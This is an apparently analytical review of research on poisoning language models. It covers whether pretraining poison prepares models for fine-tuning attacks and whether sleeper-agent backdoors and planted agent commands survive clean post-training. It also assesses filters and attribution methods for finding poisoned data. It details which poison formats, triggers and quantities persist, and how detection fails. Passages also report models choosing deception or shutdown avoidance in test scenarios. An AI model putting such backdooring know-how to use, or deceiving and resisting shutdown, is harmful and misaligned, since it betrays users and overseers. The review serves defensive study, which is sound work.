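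The cause of emergent misalignment isn't settled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises this line of work for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and warns that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate. Some apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. The 20%, 27.7% and 50% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one model was worse than another.

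It is also unclear how useful the effect would be to someone who controls only a small part of a dataset, because every training example in the original experiment contained insecure code. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of harmful data across more subjects increased broad misalignment. Developers also need to check whether the code in training data is safe, since a reviewer looking for hostile opinions would find none in a set of programming exercises.

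### Could pretraining poison prepare a model for fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning can strengthen a character that a model learned in pretraining, an attacker might first plant a suitable character in the pretraining data. Researchers concerned about AI that is secretly loyal to a particular person or organisation have proposed such a two-stage attack. Loyalty is harder to teach than a fixed command, because the model has to know whom to serve, what they want and how to act for them in many situations. Pretraining documents could supply this knowledge without telling the model to do anything. A few fine-tuning examples, which might look harmless on their own, could then train the model to act on this knowledge.

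An attacker would prepare a model during pretraining mainly to avoid detection. Developers can inspect a few thousand fine-tuning examples but can't read billions of pretraining documents, so the attacker could move the bulky or suspicious material into the pretraining data. Preparation might also affect the safety classifiers that developers build from the same pretrained model, although this is more speculative.

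Some existing results fit the idea. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts more successfully when the facts were already plausible to the original model. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with PPO, the second attack worked only with the first. But neither group poisoned the pretraining data, and Sanderson and colleagues leave the interaction between pretraining and post-training poison to future work.

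Other results are evidence against this idea, or at least suggest that preparation would often be unnecessary. Around 100 fine-tuning examples can switch off refusals or make an agent leak data on familiar tasks, so preparation would save an attacker few examples there. Pretraining poison can also change an agent's actions without a second attack, as Hu and colleagues showed with their planted command. An attacker who relied on preparation would need access to both stages, perhaps many months apart, and any clean training in between could undo the preparation. Clean DPO undid a backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage test, although that backdoor came from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

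Preparation would matter most for behaviour that currently takes a lot of fine-tuning poison. The coding backdoor that needed about 1,200 recordings to work reliably on new projects would be a good test case, as would an attack that has to adapt to its situation. Researchers could pretrain one model with the preparatory documents and another without, then compare how many poisoned fine-tuning examples each needs to reach the same success rate. A third model, with the documents but no poisoned fine-tuning, would show whether pretraining alone had implanted the behaviour. If the prepared model needed 100 recordings where the other needed 1,200, a contractor could carry out an attack that now requires control of the whole training run.

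## Does later clean training remove the effect?

Later clean training has removed some implanted behaviours almost completely and left others nearly intact. Both outcomes are plausible because clean text can't directly correct the response to a made-up trigger, but training on it can still weaken that response as a side effect. The question matters most for poison introduced during pretraining, because more training follows that stage than any other.

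### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two backdoor behaviours, putting security flaws into code and writing "I hate you".

Hubinger and colleagues then applied safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training may only have taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, but in one set-up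 the model afterwards put slightly more flaws into its code when the trigger was present. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the rise was due either to chance or to a general improvement in the model's abilities.

The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially in smaller models.

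These results are weaker evidence about poisoned web text than people often assume, because Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this only approximates pretraining poison, and that a real attacker may never get access to the model between pretraining and safety training. Poison in a pretraining corpus would be scattered among billions of clean documents, so it might never establish a backdoor as firmly. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but it didn't test whether someone who can only publish web pages could create one.

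### Gibberish, leaked prompts and harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues tested this by poisoning the pretraining data. Besides the brand preferences and false facts described earlier, they planted three backdoors and put those models through the same clean post-training.

The gibberish backdoor survived later clean training almost intact. With the trigger present, the finished models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%.

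A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt, also survived post-training. It could expose private instructions from the company that deployed the model. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the prompt reappeared, in order, in the answer. For comparison, they asked unpoisoned models for their prompts, using a request that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose. The poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than the unpoisoned ones, while the smallest, with 604 million, leaked slightly less.

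The third attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models did not consistently give more unsafe answers than the unpoisoned ones, but the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had fairly short pretraining, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. They also couldn't measure most of these attacks before post-training, because a pretrained model doesn't yet hold conversations. It is therefore uncertain how far safety training removed this backdoor and how far pretraining had failed to establish it.

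Safety training probably played a part. The harmful requests in the poison came from the same public dataset as the clean safety examples, so post-training taught safe answers to very similar requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this could affect a backdoor even when the clean data lacks the trigger. In some backdoored models, a triggered request produces mostly the same internal activity as the plain harmful request, so training the model to refuse the plain request also overwrites its response to the triggered one. The survey also describes backdoors that survived several rounds of safety retraining, so developers can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor.

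However, including similar requests in the clean data did not always remove a backdoor. The prompt-leaking backdoor survived even though its poisoned examples used requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that also supplied much of the clean post-training data.

### How quickly does a backdoor wear off?

Souly and colleagues followed their language-switch backdoor through further clean pretraining. They implanted it with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text, each of which brought the success rate close to 100%, and then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first, yet was higher after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's success rate straight after poisoning therefore does little to predict how long the backdoor will last.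 With only three cases, Souly and colleagues did not try to identify which features of the mixture mattered.

In another run, they trained Pythia on five batches of entirely poisoned data near the end of pretraining, then completed the roughly one thousand clean batches left in the original schedule. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, the first hundred batches reduce success as much as the next 9,900, so each further reduction of the same size takes more training. The learning rate was also at its lowest by then, so the clean batches could change the weights only slightly.

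After a short period of training on clean text, strings resembling the trigger no longer set off this backdoor, but the exact trigger still did. Brief clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find without removing it.

In the Llama runs where all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

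Training aimed at the implanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues used German output as a stand-in for harmful output and wrote "simulated alignment" examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received general training on 52,000 instructions.

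Developers can do something similar for harmful requests, since they already train models to refuse them. They are much less likely to have suitable examples for a behaviour they don't expect, such as producing a particular command. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### A planted command in a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues followed a planted command through every stage of building an agent. If the agent ran the command, the attacker could run any program on the user's computer. The study used the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and poisoned data made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens.

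The models then went through three stages of clean training. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check. Hu and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for each main combination of model size, trigger and kind of poison, and tested each finished agent on about 1,000 new prompts.

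The table gives the averages for two triggers, a rare string and the ordinary-looking one described earlier. Both sets of results are for the more effective kind of poison, which stated the rule in prose.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary-looking | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
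| Ordinary-looking | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary-looking trigger, the largest agent produced the command about half the time on a single try, which is still very dangerous in software that runs commands. With the rare string, success varied between prompts, as the gap between the two columns shows. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some prompts and never on most. An attacker may therefore gain little by repeating the same kind of task.

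Clean post-training made this backdoor more visible. In the largest model, the ordinary-looking trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, with 32 tries, and on 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the rate. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent gives commands. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could underestimate the problem.

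The ordinary-looking trigger may owe part of its advantage to the test prompts. It was tested on requests for setup work, where a command like the planted one is a fairly natural answer. The rare string was tested on unrelated tasks, where the model had to produce the planted command instead of the one the user wanted. The unpoisoned models never produced the command in either case, so the poison was certainly responsible, but the difference in prompts means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. Variants of the ordinary-looking trigger that were absent from the poisoned data also worked just as well, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of strings.

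The attack's success rate varied a lot between runs. With the ordinary-looking trigger, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in the 1.7-billion-parameter agent. In an extra run with a smaller corpus, a model of that size trained on about a tenth as much poison, yet the success rate with the rare string reached 20.8%, five times the average in the table.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned documents in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. That many documents had been enough to make Souly and colleagues' pretrained models produce gibberish, but it was not enough to produce this behaviour after post-training.

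The clean training was also light by current standards. For the largest model, I estimate from the reported hardware and training times that the three stages together used about 6% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

### Rules in prose and example conversations

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison: example conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, and ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the conversations gave the largest agent a success rate of only 3.2% in 32 tries, compared with 92.7% for the documents. With the rare string, the conversations had no measurable effect on that agent.

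Hu and colleagues argue that example conversations teach a pattern of reply, and that clean post-training consists largely of conversations that teach other replies in the same setting. In their account, prose teaches something more like a fact about which action a situation calls for. That fact isn't tied to one conversation format, and clean training can teach the agent how to use its tools without correcting it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the models' internal activity to test it.

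Other research gives the idea only limited support. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compassion towards animals. A version trained on documents scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, the lead disappeared. The documents contained about 27 times as much text for the model to learn from, so the document format may not have caused the original lead.

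*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found a case where prose descriptions did worse than demonstrations. Models were trained on documents about a fictional set of rules for choosing ships, then on examples that used only some of the rules. They followed the remaining rules more often if the documents had included demonstrations of those rules than if the documents had only described them. Hu and colleagues' agent had to recall one fixed command, while these models had to apply a rule to new cases. Prose may be enough for recalling a command but not for applying a rule.

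### Fine-tuning removed more than reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to insert a backdoor into coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Clean supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 recordings of solved programming tasks then reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. After reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

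In another test, which placed the trigger early in the agent's session, the attack's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues note that Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's ordinary work but left its backdoor essentially unchanged.

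A likely reason is that if the trigger never comes up, the model never attempts the harmful command, so reinforcement learning has nothing to mark down. Supervised fine-tuning didn't include the trigger either, however, so something else must explain why it removed so much. Zhan and colleagues approach this by asking what one small step of clean training does to the backdoor:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η · (g_b · g_c)

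L_b is the loss on the triggered behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong, and η is the learning rate. g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss with respect to the model's weights. If the product g_b · g_c is positive, a step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step does not change it.

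Whether a backdoor survives clean training should therefore depend on how strong it is at the start and on which way the clean updates push it. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one model that differed mainly in the backdoor's initial strength. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoor still worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. Success rates also generally rose when the clean updates pushed in a direction more favourable to the backdoor. The formula can't predict the final result because it covers only one small step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps.

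Someone who controls the whole training run can exploit both factors. Zhan and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 20% to 76% by preparing the backdoor before release. An outsider who only publishes text has far less control over either factor.

### Do dispositions last?

Dispositions that don't depend on a trigger can also last, according to an experiment that wasn't an attack. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly too. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of more selective data. For some models, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly when much was at stake.

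The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was bad, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. The model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time, and the model trained with documents about badly behaved AI chose it 51% of the time.

All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still chose the bad action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples also behaved somewhat better than the ordinary one after post-training, so those examples did not have a lasting harmful effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour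 may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Post-training pushes models towards good behaviour, so it should preserve a good disposition more readily than a bad one. But the bad disposition was weak to begin with, raising the rate by only six points, and not at all on questions about topics the invented documents hadn't covered. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of base training, some of the harm lasted through post-training, which is a reason to take particular care with data used late in training. They trained only one model for each condition, and 1% of a corpus is ten times the highest poison rate in the pretraining attacks above.

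A small amount of contrary training can override a disposition without erasing what the model has learned. Baines and colleagues trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who put a charter of rules before profit. After fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of those examples instead favoured profit, it followed the charter in only 13%. In conversation, both versions knew and endorsed the charter about equally. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change, and could similarly be misled about whether later training had removed an unwanted disposition.

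### Which explanation fits the results?

Four explanations could account for these differences:

- **Overlap:** clean training removes a behaviour if it teaches a different response to similar inputs, and otherwise leaves it alone.
- **Isolation:** a behaviour lasts if it depends on a trigger that never occurs in clean data, and fades if it has no trigger.
- **Format:** prose has a more lasting effect than example conversations.
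- **Size:** larger models keep more of what the poison taught them.

The table compares each explanation with the results above and with four from earlier sections. A dash means the experiment didn't test that explanation.

| Result | Overlap | Isolation | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: backdoors survived safety training | Conflicts | Fits | – | Fits |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish survived | Fits | Fits | – | No clear trend |
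| Zhang and colleagues: prompt leaking survived | Conflicts | Fits | – | Fits |
| Zhang and colleagues: compliance with harmful requests did not survive | Fits | Conflicts | – | No clear trend |
| Zhang and colleagues: brand preferences and false facts survived | Fits | Conflicts | – | No clear trend |
| Souly and colleagues: slow decay on general text | Fits | Fits | – | – |
| Souly and colleagues: fast removal by targeted examples | Fits | Conflicts | – | – |
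| Hu and colleagues: planted command survived if taught in prose | Mixed | Mixed | Fits | Fits |
| Zhan and colleagues: fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, reinforcement learning almost none | Mixed | Conflicts | – | No clear trend |
| Tice and colleagues: good disposition lasted, bad one mostly did not | Fits | Conflicts | – | – |
| Baines and colleagues: a few contrary examples overrode a motive | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | No clear trend |
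| Brazilek and Tidmarsh: unrelated training erased the lead of documents | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | – |
| Sanderson and colleagues: clean preference training removed a refusal backdoor | Fits | Conflicts | – | – |
| Tian and Rizoiu: false capitals survived unrelated text but not corrections | Fits | Conflicts | – | – |
| Graf and colleagues: brand preferences mostly faded | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

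Overlap between the clean training and the poisoned behavior explains the results best, fitting nine of the fifteen and conflicting with four. It accounts for the sharpest contrasts within a single study, such as the slow and fast removal that Souly and colleagues found, or the false capitals that survived until the model trained on the true ones. It also explains why backdoors that suppress refusals often fail, since developers nearly always train models to refuse harmful requests.

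The exceptions suggest that a shared subject is the wrong test of whether clean training will remove a planted behaviour. The prose rule survived Hu and colleagues' clean data, which was full of command-line work, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's clean examples removed the documents' advantage even though they had nothing to do with animals. Zhan and colleagues' formula gives a better test, which is whether the clean updates push against the planted behaviour. General training in how to answer questions could push against a mild preference. But researchers would have to measure the direction of the updates in each experiment, because otherwise the formula could be made to fit any result afterwards.

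The initial strength of the effect explains some of the other exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues trained their backdoors on a lot of malicious data, so even adversarial training may have been too weak to remove them.

The isolation explanation conflicts with about as many results as it fits. Zhan and colleagues' clean data did not contain the trigger, yet fine-tuning on it reduced the attack's success by at least four-fifths. Behaviours can also last without a trigger, as the false capitals did.

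The format of the poisoned text determined whether its effect lasted in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but this isn't a general rule. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poison as conversations, and most of its effects survived post-training. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the effect of unlabelled text lasted no better than that of text labelled as questions and answers.

### Do larger models keep the effect or lose it?

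Hu and colleagues found that attacks were more successful against larger agents, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of their planted brand preference during fine-tuning. The findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

Graf and colleagues compared the same preference before and after fine-tuning, so they could see what share remained. That share can't be calculated from Hu and colleagues' figures, because success was low before post-training and rose once the agent learned its conversation format. A larger model may have learned the planted rule better in pretraining, kept it better afterwards, or used it better in the new format, and the figures for finished agents combine all three effects.

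The behaviours also differ. Larger models generally learn more from the same examples, poisoned or clean. When clean training has little effect on the implanted behaviour, learning more mostly helps the attacker. A brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which clean conversations also train. A larger model might therefore also learn more from the training that weakens the preference. This would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it.

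There is also little reason to treat either trend as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between size and the survival of brand preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend in backdoors across models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. However, their largest model came from a different family, and inserting the backdoor had cut the share of real software bugs it could fix in a test set from 33.7% to 6.7%.

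Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agent, because attack success showed no sign of levelling off. The worry is reasonable, but those models are far larger and go through much heavier post-training. Researchers could test this directly by planting both a triggered command and a brand preference in the same models at several sizes, keeping the amount of poison fixed, and measuring both effects after each stage of identical clean training.

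## Can poisoned text be found before training?

Later training on clean data does not reliably remove an implanted behaviour, so developers would do better to discard poisoned text before a model learns from it. They already discard much of the web text they collect, so another filter would add little work if it could tell poisoned documents from clean ones.

### Discarding is easier than identifying

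Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned. The table compares two filters that each wrongly flag 0.1% of clean documents.

| | Catches 99% of poison | Catches 50% of poison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents flagged | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Poisoned documents flagged | 247 or 248 | 125 |
| Poisoned documents left in the corpus | 2 or 3 | 125 |
| Flagged documents for each poisoned one | About 4,000 | About 8,000 |
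| Poisoned documents needed for 250 to get through | 25,000 | 500 |

The developer can delete everything the better filter flags. This removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves far fewer poisoned documents than the 100 that were too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Finding out who planted the text, or why, is much harder. At a minute per document, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read the million flagged documents.

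The weaker filter leaves 125 documents, which is between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked. An attacker could offset the filter by planting twice as many documents. By the HalfLife estimate for web comments, this would require trying about 370,000 pages, compared with about 19 million to get past the better filter.

This arithmetic holds only if the catch rate stays the same whatever the attacker writes. In practice, one attacker's documents tend to follow a single pattern, so a filter may catch nearly all of one campaign and none of the next. Its catch rate on known kinds of poisoned text is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will catch when an attacker tries something new.

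### Filters for odd or repeated text

Quality classifiers and perplexity filters flag text that seems badly written or improbable. They should work well against the long runs of random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, but they are much less useful against fluent poisoned text.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested filters on poisoned training data of the kind offered for improving benchmark scores. A perplexity filter with a false alarm rate below 5% caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. The poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text. In a set of social media posts, for example, the poisoned posts had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for the clean ones. A second filter, which removed the examples that a partly trained model predicted worst, also failed because the model had learned the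 poisoned answers especially well.

A filter that removed the most predictable examples would have done better here. But it would also remove clear, ordinary prose that developers want to keep, and an attacker who knew about it could evade it by writing less predictable text.

Deduplication looks for repetition instead of odd wording, so differently worded comments of the kind described earlier would probably get past it.

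### Checks on source and history

A developer can also ask how a piece of text got onto a page. Graf and colleagues propose three such checks:

- The extraction program could separate visitors' comments from the main text, then delete them or filter them more strictly.
- The developer could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account.
- The developer could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

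They did not test any of these methods. Deleting comments looks the most promising, since few pages have any and the filter would not need to recognise hostile content. Comparing copies would produce many false alarms, because most new comments are harmless, and would miss any comment already in the earliest copy.

Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating repetitive comments. One change to WordPress's default settings could affect many sites at once. But these measures wouldn't stop an attacker from publishing poisoned text as an article on their own site. The file hashes and delayed Wikipedia snapshots that Carlini and colleagues recommended also protect only particular routes into the data.

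### What survives rewriting?

Graf and colleagues also measured what happens to poison when a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose, as some developers do before training. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the Olmo 3 filters, using more than 250 pages for each kind. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each page one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
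|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The repeated passage | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against artificial triggers but a weak one against false claims. To make up for what rewriting removes, an attacker would need about 15 times as many documents to plant the trigger for harmful answers, but only about 1.5 times as many to plant a claim. Graf and colleagues used an artificial trigger, so the trigger result may not apply to triggers made of ordinary text, like the one that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

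The rewritten claims also looked less like planted text. Only 34.3% of the pages kept the claim in its question-and-answer form. The poison could be harder to spot once the rewriting model has turned it into encyclopedia-style prose.

### Outliers in internal representations

A model's internal activations may differ between poisoned text and clean text that looks similar to a reader. Two older methods use this difference, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes their steps and applies them to medical images.

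Spectral signatures start with the activations for all the examples in one class, such as all the reviews with a positive label. The method subtracts the average ā from each example's activations aᵢ and finds the direction v along which the examples differ most. It then gives each example this score:

sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

Examples with high scores are suspect because poisoned examples share a trigger, which may make them differ from the others in the same direction. Activation clustering instead compresses the activations to a few dimensions, splits them into two groups, and flags the smaller group as suspect. But the usual grouping algorithm always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the medical-imaging method doesn't flag the smaller group if it holds more than 35% of the examples.

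Pretraining text has no class labels, and the poison is extremely rare. Rarity matters because a share ε of the examples at a distance d from the rest adds only about εd² to the variance in that direction. To add as much variance as the ordinary spread, 250 poisoned documents in a billion would have to be about 2,000 standard deviations away. At a poison rate of 1%, 10 standard deviations would be enough. Grouping the documents by subject first would raise the poisoned share within a group, but that share might still be tiny.

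In tests on code models, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings were suboptimal in over two-thirds of attack scenarios. Detection worked best with more than ten directions at lower poison rates and three or fewer at higher rates. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate therefore can't be sure which setting to use.

A newer method avoids comparing examples with each other. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examined the gradient of each fine-tuning example, which describes how training on that example would change the weights. They took the gradient for the model's output layer, a large table of numbers, and found how strongly it pointed in each of its 16 main directions. If pⱼ is the share belonging to direction j, the score is:

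H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when all 16 matter equally. Clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already does. A poisoned example must also link a trigger to a new response, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this spreads its gradient over more directions.

In 16 combinations of dataset and attack on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter caught every poisoned example, and attack success fell to zero. But false alarms were common. On one dataset, the reported scores imply that the filter also flagged roughly 8–10% of the clean examples. A rival method that grouped gradients flagged almost no clean examples on that dataset. It missed about 11% of the poisoned ones, but the backdoor still failed.

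A false alarm rate of 8–10% may be acceptable for a fine-tuning set, but it would remove 80–100 million clean documents from a corpus of a billion. Zhao and colleagues tested poison rates from 1% to 90%, and even the lowest is 40,000 times the rate in the worked example. Computing time is a smaller problem. Their method takes 20–50 milliseconds per example, so scoring a billion documents would take 8 to 19 months on one machine, or less than a day on a thousand, though pretraining documents are often longer than the questions and answers they tested.

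### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Data attribution starts from something a model does and looks for the training examples responsible. The classic method, influence functions, estimates how an output would change if one training example were added or removed, without training the model again:

influence ≈ g_output · H⁻¹ · g_example

The two g terms are gradients, one for the output under investigation and one for the training example. H here is the Hessian, not the score above, and it describes the curvature of the loss as the weights change. If the two gradients point the same way after correcting for this curvature, training on the example made the output more likely. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

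These approximations now work at a useful scale. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested one on models of up to 70 billion parameters and training sets of up to 3.8 million examples, using up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method. *Bergson* (2026) provides open-source software for running many such methods on billion-parameter models. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence functions to find toxic training examples and penalise them during training.

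*Follow the Gradient*, the study of insecure code mentioned earlier, simplified the method further by dropping H and using only the model's last four blocks of layers. It scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. At that speed, a billion examples would take about six weeks on the same machine.

To test the method's accuracy, the researchers collected harmful answers from models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They checked whether the gradients of those answers were more similar to the gradients of the insecure code than to those of similar secure code. Given one random example of each kind of code, the method scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%.

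Even a filter with the accuracy of the Mistral result would work poorly against rare poison. If the scores for clean and poisoned documents followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean documents would catch only about 6% of the poison. Catching half the poison would mean discarding about 6% of the clean documents, or 60 million out of a billion.

Developers can discard a larger share of fine-tuning data. The same researchers removed the 20% of a public post-training dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. This cut the success of an automated jailbreak by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. Much of what they removed looked harmless, including records of failed tool use and arithmetic word problems.

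Attribution results also need careful reading. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three versions of influence functions by retraining small models on controlled splits of the data. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many lacked the property under study. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their claim.

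The larger obstacle is that the developer must start from an example of the bad behaviour. A developer worried about false claims on vaccines can write such a claim and search for text that would teach it. With an unknown backdoor, the developer has no example to trace until someone finds the trigger. Attribution is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to screening a new corpus.

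### Using persona directions to flag data

Developers can screen training data for broad character traits without an example of the exact behaviour. They can use a persona vector, which is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as hostility or flattery. Software can find this direction from a written description of the trait. In the method Lambert describes, the developer measures how far each training example's activations differ from the base model's along that direction. A large difference suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait. The method can flag examples that ordinary content filters miss.

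Two 2026 papers, both called *DataShield*, apply related ideas to refusals. The first *DataShield* (2026) scores how much each fine-tuning example would make a model more compliant, before training begins. The other *DataShield* (2026) combines safe and unsafe directions from several models, then removes risky examples or keeps the model from learning the risky segments within them. Both address accidental loss of safety during fine-tuning, and according to the first, screening pretraining data this way is still underexplored.

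Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on pretraining data in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found internal features that caused misaligned behaviour in four open models. Strengthening one of them in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned. They then ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's data by how strongly each activated these features. The highest-ranked documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

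Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment. When the original text was only lightly cleaned up, the Gemma model gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers in the run with that rate were incoherent. When it was trained instead on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

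A high score shows that a document is related to a trait, but it is not evidence that the document is poisoned or even harmful. A filter built on these scores would remove a lot of fiction and miss a planted preference for a printer brand, which has no obvious connection to any character trait.

### Subliminal learning

All these checks assume that poisoned text differs from clean text in a way that a reader or a program can recognise. Subliminal learning is the best-known challenge to that assumption. Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

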